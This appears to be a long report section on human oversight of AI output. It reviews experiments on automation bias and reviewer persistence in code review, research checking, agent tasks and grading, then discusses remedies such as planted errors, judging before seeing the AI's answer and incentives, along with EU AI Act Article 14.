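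### Searching published research for errors

The comparison with unaided people comes from Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They gave 288 researchers, in 103 teams usually of three, up to seven hours to check published social-science papers. Each team reran the original code to reproduce selected results, looked for errors in the code and data, and proposed extra tests of the findings. The organisers chose at random which teams worked without AI, which could use ChatGPT however they liked, and which had to let ChatGPT lead. The AI-led teams were not allowed to read the paper or look at the code and data themselves.

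The errors were real mistakes in real papers, so the task was closer to professional review than solving fraction problems or puzzles is. An error counted as major if it could in principle affect the paper's claims, for example by distorting one of the main variables.

| Result | No AI (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
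| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

After adjusting for differences between teams and events, Brodeur and colleagues estimate that AI-assisted teams found about one fewer major error than teams without AI (95% interval 0.3 to 1.7 fewer). The difference in minor errors could be due to chance. Among teams without AI, the standard deviation for major errors was 2.6, well above their average of 1.7, so a few very successful teams probably account for much of the gap. In a further analysis, teams without AI that used Stata, a statistics program, found significantly more major errors than all the other groups.

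Nobody knows how many errors each paper contained, so the number found doesn't show what share was caught. But the organisers knew of some errors that they had not made public, and they could calculate what share of those each team missed. On average, teams missed about 85%. AI-assisted teams missed 4 percentage points more than teams without AI, with an interval from 5 points fewer to 14 more, and AI-led teams missed 15 points more than teams without AI. These estimates imply catch rates of roughly 22% without AI, 18% with AI help and 7% with the AI in the lead. The interval for AI help includes both a small benefit and the loss of more than half of the unaided catch rate.

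A major error can also be easy to find. When the researchers sorted errors by type, AI-assisted teams found as many errors in the data preparation as teams without AI. They found fewer in the statistical analysis, where the code often did something different from what the article described. Spotting such a mismatch requires understanding the paper, so one might expect people to miss it if they had left some of the reading to the AI. But the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), and the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

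The experiment recorded how long teams took to find their first error, but that doesn't show whether AI-assisted teams put less effort into the rest of the search. Teams without AI found their first major error after 111 minutes on average and AI-assisted teams after 130, a difference that could be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that researchers with a personal stake in reproducibility may have made a special effort when working without AI, while researchers with ChatGPT may have felt that it shared the responsibility. Everyone became a co-author of the paper regardless of how well their team did, and nobody earned anything extra for finding errors.

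However, among the AI-assisted teams, those that sent ChatGPT more prompts tended to find more errors. If people had been using the AI as a substitute for searching, we would expect the heaviest users to find the fewest. This difference could be due to chance too, and teams that send many prompts may just work harder in general.

Another possible explanation is that ChatGPT gave poor help. The AI-led teams found so few errors that it probably had little to offer the AI-assisted teams, who would have spent time prompting it and reading its replies. The experiment took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are much weaker than current models, so a better assistant might reverse the result.

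AI reviewers still have difficulty finding errors, though. On *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark of 584 code review cases with known defects, the best systems caught about a third of the defects. One tool, Gemini Code Assist, caught only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team could reasonably be pleased with those comments and never learn how many defects the tool missed.

### Busy checking that misses the fault

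People can do plenty of checking and still miss a silent defect. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people worked through six tasks, including the booking task described earlier, with a coding agent whose first attempt the researchers controlled. Each person received correct code on two tasks, code with a silent defect on two, and code that visibly failed the automated checks on two. A comment beside the failed checks explained what was wrong.

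Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 65 of the 71 attempts, people did something beyond running the required checks, such as trying an example or asking the agent about its code, so inactivity was rarely the problem.

In the billing task, the agent wrote a function that works out what each member owes. It should add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's code also ignored refunds. With some invented amounts, a reviewer's tests might go like this:

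| What the reviewer tries | Correct total | Total from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| A $40 charge | $40 | $40 |
| A $40 charge and a cancelled $25 charge | $40 | $40 |
| A $40 charge and a $40 refund | $0 | $40 |

A reviewer could run the first two tests repeatedly with different amounts and see nothing wrong. The second test is sensible, since it checks a rule in the task description. Asking the agent to check its own code might not help either. To find the fault, the reviewer has to try a refund or read the code closely enough to notice how it handles refunds.

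This was the easiest of the six defects, and nine of the 12 people who faced it fixed it. The task description mentions refunds, so trying one is a fairly obvious test. It is much less obvious to try two back-to-back classes, as the booking task required.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in each of the 43 unsuccessful attempts. The explanations in the last column are inferences from those descriptions, because the study did not measure causes directly.

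| How the attempt failed | Attempts | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 | Low persistence or misplaced trust |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 | Low persistence, misplaced trust or weak skill |
| Tested a real risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 | Weak skill or bad luck |
| Produced output that showed the fault but did not recognise it | 5 | Weak skill or inattention |
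| Recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 | Weak skill or giving up on the repair |

The last four people found the error but didn't fix it, so the published catch rate of 39% excludes them. Including them, the rate was 32 of 71, or 45%.

Low persistence or misplaced trust could explain the 29 of 43 failures in the first two rows. In the other 14, people tested risks specific to the task, so lack of effort is a less likely explanation. The 23 general checks are the hardest to interpret. Someone who reruns the supplied example and stops may not feel like doing more, may believe that a pass is enough, or may be unable to think of a better test. One participant said they had assumed the solution was correct because both the tests and the required checks passed. Another said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more if the work had been serious.

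The longer times on the defects people fixed included repairs, so they don't show that people spent longer reading and thinking. The share of time spent without typing is slightly more informative. It was 62% on defects people fixed and 43% on those they missed. Applied to the average times, that is roughly 6.7 minutes compared with 2.5, while the time spent typing differed by less than a minute. People may have spent the extra time without typing on reading and thinking, or on waiting for the agent to repair its code.

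There is better evidence that many failures were not due to a lack of programming skill. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in that first round and 51% in the second. They did extra checks about as often (92% of attempts in the first round and 91% in the second), but they recognised the fault more often (31% in the first round and 54% in the second).

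Three short tasks are too few to make anyone a much better programmer. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap, so they checked more thoroughly afterwards. In the stopping model, this reviewer has raised their estimate of the chance of an error. Familiarity with this kind of task may also have helped, which can't be ruled out because everyone got the feedback.

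Everyone had to use the agent, so the experiment can't show how many of these faults people would have caught in a colleague's code, or how many they would have introduced themselves. It also gives no sign that regular AI use had made people worse at checking, since participants who often delegated multi-step tasks to AI fixed about as many silent defects as those who rarely did. But with only 36 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

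### After a visible failure

Seeing an AI fail might make people more careful with its next piece of work, and a single success might then make them complacent again. In the same experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task just before had visibly failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

But the first figure comes from 12 people and the second from six. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.046), and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. Different people also faced different tasks at each point, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

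The numbers also fit the explanation poorly. People fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If their alertness had simply worn off after a correct task, the rate should have returned to about 39%, not dropped to 9%. A success straight after a failure may be especially reassuring, but it seems at least as likely that the six people were weaker programmers or had bad luck.

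Even the 39% includes attempts by people who had already seen the agent fail. Half of those attempts were in the second round, and everyone had seen a visible failure in the first. A better test would vary the number of correct tasks after a failure and use far more people. The result would matter for review work because an agent may produce dozens of good patches between a visible failure and the next silent defect.

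### Why reviewers' confidence is a poor guide

People who missed silent defects were usually confident that their code met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 unsuccessful attempts (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when people had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not, so a manager who asked people how confident they were would learn very little about whether they had fixed it.

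People also did not seem to know which tasks were difficult. The share of silent defects they fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across the six tasks, while their average confidence stayed between 3.83 and 4.50. After learning how they had done in the first round, they caught more errors in the second, but felt just as sure about the ones they still missed. Their average confidence on silent-defect tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

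Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on average for the one they fixed. Some of this difference may be hindsight, since finding a defect gives people reason to think they were thorough. The ratings were useful only for comparing one person's work on different tasks. People who generally rated themselves high did not spend more time or run more tests than people who rated themselves low.

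Reviewers can also become more confident without catching more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an AI agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and records its steps in text and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

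The third study compared the usual record with a redesigned display, which listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, with links to the evidence for each. Every participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and used each display for four.

| Measure | Usual record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Confidence when people caught a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
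| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Time when people accepted a wrong answer | 252 seconds | 234 seconds |

The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in overall accuracy came entirely from correct answers, two of which people had wrongly rejected with the usual record. The new display therefore did not help people catch more errors, but it made them more confident about the ones they missed. The rise in confidence is uncertain because it is based on only 11 missed errors per display.

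People who accepted wrong answers in this study did not give up much sooner than people who caught them. The times don't include repairs, so they are a cleaner measure than those in the programming experiment. But the researchers asked everyone to aim for five minutes per answer, which probably evened out the times. Participants could also use the web to redo the agent's work, and several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life, so low persistence might explain more of the misses in ordinary work than it did in the laboratory.

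### When the agent's account looks reasonable

The display itself may have misled people. It put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had recorded as met, even if the record was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think these ticks may have contributed to the extra confidence. A reviewer who checked the whole list carefully could still have reached the wrong answer, because the list repeated the agent's mistake.

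Their first study shows how small such mistakes can be. Participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three then got the right answer. The relevant evidence was often in the record but hard to find, and many participants complained that the record was long and repetitive.

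Some people saw a warning sign and carried on. One noticed that the agent was not using the official website, said that this rather defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. This person had already spotted the problem, so more skill would not have helped much. They may have let it go because of misplaced trust, low persistence or a reasonable judgment that the answer mattered little in a study.

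The second study summarised the agent's work as a flowchart of its steps, a short explanation with links to the evidence, or a checklist of requirements and assumptions. People recognised 39% of wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52% with the linked explanation and 65% with the checklist. Each figure comes from only about 23 judgements, and each summary was used with a different set of questions, so easier questions may explain the checklist's lead. The third study balanced the questions and found no such benefit from the new display, even though that display was built around the checklist.

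The reasons people gave are more informative than the percentages. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable or was much like what they would have done. But a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out every step correctly. An agent can search for ticket prices, open the right page and do the arithmetic correctly, but start from a price it made up, and a flowchart would still show a good plan.

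Others cited the evidence on the screen as a reason to accept a wrong answer, and some believed they had checked everything when they had not opened all the screenshots. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, which a list of completed steps doesn't show. These problems come partly from poor evidence and partly from trusting it too much. The study had no group that answered the questions without the agent, so it can't show whether people would have made fewer mistakes on their own.

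### Whether people go easier on an AI's mistakes

To isolate the effect of trust, researchers can show everyone the same error and change only who supposedly made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and then gave their own mark. A random half read that a colleague had given the 5, and the other half read that an AI system had given it.

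Some teachers saw an exercise that deserved 8 and others saw one that deserved 2, so the mark of 5 was always wrong, either too harsh or too lenient. The teachers had a list of which of the five parts of the student's answer were correct, so weak skill or poor evidence could explain little of any error in their marking. The researchers measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the right one.

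| Error in the original mark | Average gap if a colleague gave it | Average gap if an AI gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less fully when they thought an AI, rather than a colleague, had given them. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the gap for a colleague's mark. The averages in the table differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. For lenient marks, the difference could be due to chance.

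Because the label was assigned at random, the difference for harsh marks must come from how teachers reacted to the source. But that difference is only a small part of their error. Teachers were still 1.38 points out on average when they believed a colleague had given the harsh mark, and they were further out after lenient marks, whichever source was named. Perhaps the 5 they were shown influenced them regardless of its source, or they disagreed with the official marking scheme. Some may not have tried hard, since the survey took about seven minutes and the only reward was a 50-cent donation to charity. No group marked the exercise without seeing the 5, so the experiment can't separate these explanations or measure over-reliance in the strict sense.

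It is unclear why an AI's harsh marks in particular are so persuasive. Megalokonomou suggests in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people take strictness as a sign of competence. The data give this only limited support. Teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's for both kinds of error, although the difference was smaller for harsh marks. These ratings are hard to reconcile with the paper's analysis of causes, in which the AI label raises perceived ability. Teachers also gave the ratings after choosing their own mark, so some may have been justifying that choice.

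Monash Business School also reports that younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh mark from an AI. The estimates for those groups are larger, but some intervals overlap, so Goulas and colleagues advise caution. An organisation would be unwise to choose reviewers by age on this evidence.

Other professionals rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that seeing an AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. If reviewers miss errors that the AI has flagged for the same reason, encouraging them to be more sceptical of AI would lead them to miss more.

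An AI label can also make people look at code for longer. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software professionals as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which ones. Participants looked at a passage for longer when it was labelled, by up to 60% for more complex code. Their eyes moved across the code in steps of about the same length with or without the label, which the researchers take to mean that they read labelled code no more thoroughly.

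People may have spent the extra time because of how the label was designed, rather than because they were suspicious of AI. The label highlighted the passage, which made it more noticeable, and included the instruction that had supposedly produced it, which gave people something to compare the code with. Fourteen of the 32 participants used that instruction in their review. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. In their own experiment, they told participants that nobody would assess their performance, and they planted faults in the files but did not count how many people found. It is therefore unknown whether looking longer helped participants find more faults.

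## Ways to keep people checking in approval work

In the stopping model, a reviewer searches for longer if they expect more errors, care more about finding them, or find each minute of checking less of a burden. Greater skill also raises the catch rate. Most remedies act mainly on one or two of these factors. Researchers have tested how several remedies affect accuracy, but almost none have been tested for their effect on persistence.

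| Remedy | What it mainly changes | Evidence on accuracy | Evidence on persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Effort made before the answer appears | A randomised experiment with non-experts | None |
| Seeded errors with feedback | Believed error rate | Laboratory searches; airport data on measurement | None |
| Fewer, better-chosen approvals | Believed error rate, felt cost | A large fact-checking experiment | None |
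| Unaided practice and rotation | Skill, fatigue | Small or indirect studies | None |
| Accountability and pay | The reviewer's stake | Several experiments, with mixed results | None |
| Hints in place of answers | Skill, perhaps felt cost | Randomised studies of learning | A comparison of people who chose hints with people who chose answers |

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Requiring reviewers to record a judgement before they see the AI's makes them do at least some of the search alone. This requirement is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick decisions to make people think.

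Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs online with 199 people. Participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers with explanations, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion at once. Under the first forcing design, people had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer. Under the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and under the third, they had to click a button to see it.

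| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs recovered just under half of the accuracy people lost to the AI's wrong suggestions. But they didn't improve accuracy over all the meals, which implies people did slightly worse when the AI was right (roughly 67% against 72%, though this could be chance). The designs are worth using when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

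The three designs did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that answering first works better than waiting. People who answered first did so without help, so about half of their first answers should have been right on the meals where the AI was wrong. Unless answering first did much better than the other two designs, many of these people must have dropped a right answer after seeing the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues point out that recording the first judgement leaves an audit trail, which would at least show an organisation how often this happens.

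People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) but not more difficult. Buçinca and colleagues also report that on the full task, which included finding the best replacement, the designs helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't. Both groups improved by similar amounts at spotting the ingredient, which is more like finding an error.

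It is still unclear when people should make their own judgement before seeing an AI's. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate, their evidence and their confidence before they see a language model's output, but leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or entrench a wrong first answer. According to *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a private first judgement can preserve independent evidence, while early advice can supply knowledge that the person lacks. By that reasoning, judging first suits reviewers who know the code more than it suits those who are new to it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also warns that interrupting people too much can add to their mental load and lower performance or trust.

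None of this work measured how long people persisted. A reviewer who wants to get on can satisfy the rule by typing a guess.

### Planting errors and telling people what they missed

Airports have planted errors in live work for at least two decades. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The machine then shows the screener whether they found or missed the planted item (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). If the screener raises an alarm when no item was planted, the machine reports that too, and staff inspect the bag.

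Reviewers who keep missing silent defects come to underestimate how common errors are. Planting errors in the work helps correct this by making errors more common and giving reviewers feedback that reveals some of their misses.

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patches contain a real error. With the values in the worked example, a reviewer who knows this doesn't check at all. If the organisation plants errors in another 50, the error rate rises to 10%, and the reviewer spends up to 3.7 minutes on each patch and catches 53% of errors. The number of real errors that get through falls from 50 to about 24. The checking takes about 60 hours per 1,000 patches, or 138 minutes for each real error found, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error does more harm than the loss of 138 minutes of a reviewer's time. The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, and that the reviewer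 cares as much about finding them. Someone must also write the planted errors and make sure none reaches the finished product.

The largest study of the airport system, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), tests how well it measures detection. The study covers 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. The airport aimed to plant an image in 2.9% of bags. It also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. An increase of one standard deviation in a screener's score on planted images went with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item in a covert test.

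That is good evidence that planted errors can show who detects more. There was no comparison group working without them, so we can't tell whether they also make people detect more. Screeners did get better at finding the planted images over the four years, but they may have come to recognise them. Each type of machine drew on about 1,000 pictures, and the airport replaced as few as 10% of them a year. Buser and colleagues also found that screeners caught a smaller share of the real items than of the planted ones, so catching 90% of planted errors doesn't mean catching 90% of real ones.

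Wolfe and colleagues' laboratory search experiments provide better evidence of improvement. Short periods when targets appeared often, with feedback, helped people find rare targets. People also raised more false alarms, which in code review would mean sending back more good patches.

Feedback can also mislead. When the machine reports that an alarm did not involve a planted image, a screener may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the covert tests. A code reviewer who thinks only planted errors matter could make a similar mistake.

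Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors in the output of AI agents and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. They also warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without reviewing any better. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends a gentler version, sharing the results anonymously with the whole team. But a team average can hide a few people who approve nearly everything, a pattern one would expect from the skip rates in the fractions experiments.

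### How many seeded errors a measurement needs

Organisations can easily read too much into a few planted errors. If reviewers catch 60 of 100, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.096

or about 10 percentage points. The true catch rate is probably somewhere between 50% and 70%.

Detecting a change requires enough planted errors in both periods. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level, an organisation needs roughly

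n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

or about 80 planted errors in each period. A fall from 80% to 70% would need about 290 in each.

If one in every 20 cases contains a planted error, a reviewer has to handle 1,600 cases to see 80 planted errors. At 20 cases a day, that takes 80 working days, and the second period takes another 80. Most organisations will therefore have a figure for a team much sooner than for one reviewer. The formula treats each planted error as an independent trial, so it understates the uncertainty in the team figure if a few reviewers account for most of the misses.

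The errors also need to be equally hard in both periods. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 75% of the defects on one task and 8% on another, so a change in the mix of errors could easily produce a 20-point fall even if the reviewers hadn't changed. Drawing the errors for both periods at random from one pool avoids this.

The airport data suggest that comparing individuals takes many planted errors. Buser and colleagues use reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough comparison. Decisions that affect someone's job need at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. The number of images needed rose as screeners approached a perfect score, because their scores then differed less. An organisation should therefore stop using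 planted errors that everybody finds.

### What a low override rate can hide

Many organisations already record how often reviewers reject or change the AI's output. Leaving aside false alarms, this override rate is the AI's error rate multiplied by the reviewer's catch rate. An override rate of 2% could therefore mean that the AI is wrong on 2% of cases and the reviewer catches every error, or that it is wrong on 20% and the reviewer catches a tenth of those errors, missing 180 per 1,000 cases.

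A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, because it can mean that the AI has improved or that the reviewers have stopped looking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for overrides that decline over time and for review times that stay flat as the agent's work gets more complex. Either is a good reason to investigate, but only testing reviewers on known errors or carefully reviewing a random sample a second time can show which explanation is right.

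Raising the override rate is not a sensible goal either. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study made worse decisions because they overrode an AI that was right 85% of the time.

### Fewer and better-chosen approvals

AI agents often ask for permission to continue, and people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue and suggest letting agents take specified low-risk actions without asking, using software for checks that need no judgement, and presenting related changes as one batch. Fewer requests should make each one less tiring to check. Choosing well which requests people review also raises the share that contain errors, which gives people more reason to look.

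In the stopping model, filtering patches before review can catch more real errors than planting fake ones, and in less time. Suppose a filter picks out 250 of the same 1,000 patches, and these contain 40 of the 50 real errors. The error rate among them is 16%, so the reviewer searches each one for up to 6.4 minutes and catches 72% of the 40 errors. About 21 errors get through in total, including the ten the filter missed, and checking takes 25 hours instead of 60. But if the 250 patches contained only 25 of the errors, about 37 would get through.

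This approach therefore depends on how well the filter chooses which cases people review. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, decisions were 2.6 percentage points more accurate when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest than when people decided every case with the AI's estimate in view. Their AI's confidence was well calibrated. If an AI's confidence is poorly calibrated, the errors it confidently accepts never reach a person. Having people review a random sample of the unflagged cases would show how often this happens, although finding rare errors would take a large sample.

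Limiting the number of checks also makes commercial sense. In American Banker, Patrick Hall of George Washington University imagines an AI that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. The bank might as well have done the work by hand. Hall thinks companies will be tempted to leave such hours out of their accounts of what AI saves. A manager who ignores those hours, instead of deciding which documents deserve them, will probably get quick approvals of every document.

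### Working without the AI, and rotation

The World Economic Forum article compares reviewers to pilots, who must regularly fly without the autopilot. It argues that organisations should require reviewers to practise working without AI, rather than rely on them to do it voluntarily. The aim is to maintain their skill, and perhaps also a realistic sense of how long unaided work takes.

The evidence that regular practice without AI helps is indirect. In a small flight-simulation experiment, people who alternated between automation and manual work every ten minutes did about as well at manual work as people who had never had the automation. The patent lawyers and experienced Norwegian endoscopists who had worked with AI for months showed no clear loss of skill when they worked without it, so some reviewers may not need the practice. Nobody has established how much practice is enough for those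 who do need it.

If a review takes twice as long without AI as with it, doing one review in ten without AI adds 10% to the total time. The AI can still check those cases after the reviewer has judged them, so they need not be less safe. The organisation also gets a regular record of what its reviewers can do alone.

How an organisation schedules work without AI could affect reviewers' persistence. Liu and colleagues found that people gave up more often just after losing their AI help, and reviewers who switch frequently between aided and unaided work lose that help repeatedly. If the effect fades within a few cases, a whole morning without AI would be better practice than single cases scattered through the day, but nobody has compared the two schedules.

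Rotation can also mean moving people to a different job before their attention fades. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners changed position about every 20 minutes, which is within Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet display. Code review is more varied than watching a display, so the right interval may be longer. Each change also takes time because the new reviewer must work out what the code is for. American Banker reports that Coney recommends rotating reviews between teams, appointing a different "AI skeptic" each week, and bringing in outside experts who are not used to the system. These proposals are reasonable, but the article reports no tests of them.

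### Giving reviewers a reason to care

A reviewer may know that errors are common and be able to find them, but gain little from finding them. In the earlier example, finding an error was worth ten times as much to the organisation as to the reviewer, who didn't check at all. Making it worth as much to the reviewer as to the organisation would raise the catch rate from zero to 90%, and would take about 190 hours per 1,000 patches.

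Holding people accountable for their decisions might keep them checking. Wilkins, in a thesis, cites a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but describes research on accountability in work with automation as surprisingly scarce. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Holding some of the pilots accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. Professional pilots probably feel responsible already, so being held accountable in an experiment would add little. It might have more effect on a reviewer whose approvals nobody ever looks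 at.

Paying people for accuracy seems to help them resist bad AI advice. In the experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, it made people override the AI more often and get more answers right. It did much less to make them admit uncertainty, raising the share of "don't know" answers from 1% to 7% among people with AI advice. People with neither advice nor money at stake gave that answer 35% of the time. An approval form could include an "I can't tell" option that sends the case to someone else, but reviewers who see an AI answer may seldom use it.

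Shaw and Nave also found that people rejected wrong advice about twice as often when they had incentives and immediate feedback. Both require someone to know the right answer. An organisation knows the answer when it plants the errors itself, so it could reward reviewers for finding them. It would also have to count false alarms, or reviewers could earn the reward by rejecting everything.

It may be simpler to remove rewards for speed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping targets that discourage scrutiny and barring people from approving output they benefit from. American Banker reports that when Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safeguards, 34% chose reviewers who defer to the AI and 27% chose misaligned incentives. The survey collected opinions, so it doesn't show how much risk either factor poses.

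### Hints in place of answers

Hints are the only remedy here with any evidence on persistence. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who had asked the AI mainly for hints skipped fewer of the later problems than those who had asked for answers. The hint group's skip rate also rose less between the easy problems at the start and the harder test, by 4 percentage points compared with 6 in the control group and 11 among people who asked for answers. But people chose how to use the AI, so the hints may not have caused the difference.

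Randomised studies support giving hints instead of answers, though for outcomes other than persistence. Test scores fell after people used plain chat, but not after they used Bastani and colleagues' tutor, which gave hints and withheld answers. In the study by Maier and colleagues, which did not measure persistence, feedback that led people to ask for fewer complete answers improved scores. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people who got direct answers came to rely on the system more and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors.

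For the booking code, a direct answer would be that the comparison should be "less than", while a hint would be to try booking two classes back to back. With the hint, the reviewer has to run the test and understand the result, and may think of similar tests for the next patch. This takes longer, and many reviewers would probably prefer the answer. A hint also points the reviewer to what the AI already suspects, so it won't help with a fault the AI has overlooked. A stricter design would show the reviewer evidence without a verdict.

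### What Article 14 asks for, and when

The high-risk systems for which the EU's AI Act requires human oversight include safety components of regulated products and systems for uses such as education and credit scoring, so a good deal of ordinary code review falls outside the requirement. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page says that people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, must enable overseers to:

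- understand its capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

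The AI Act's high-risk rules, including Article 14, do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The Annex III rules would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The regulation also weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to support their learning.

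### Whether nominal review would satisfy the law

A company could try to comply by adding a warning about automation bias, an override button and a named reviewer who approves everything. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will treat the awareness duty as a requirement to post a notice. A notice would probably achieve little, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. Article 14 also places the awareness duty on the provider, although many causes of the bias, such as workload, depend on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Spatola calls the likely result "procedural theater". According to the World Economic Forum article, a rule can guarantee the chance to intervene but not the ability to tell when intervention is needed.

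Laux and Ruschemeier reply that Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a warning that has no effect does not satisfy it. On their reading, evidence that reviewers are deferring to the AI could count against the provider. They also argue that deployers share the duty, because Article 26 requires them to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They want the Act's forthcoming technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI.

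The reply is a persuasive reading of the text, but it would be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that one bad approval can't show that a reviewer was biased, and that repeating the work as an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on experts who look at the conditions of review and at records such as how long each decision took. Decision time alone is weak evidence, because a quick approval may be a reasonable response to an accurate AI.

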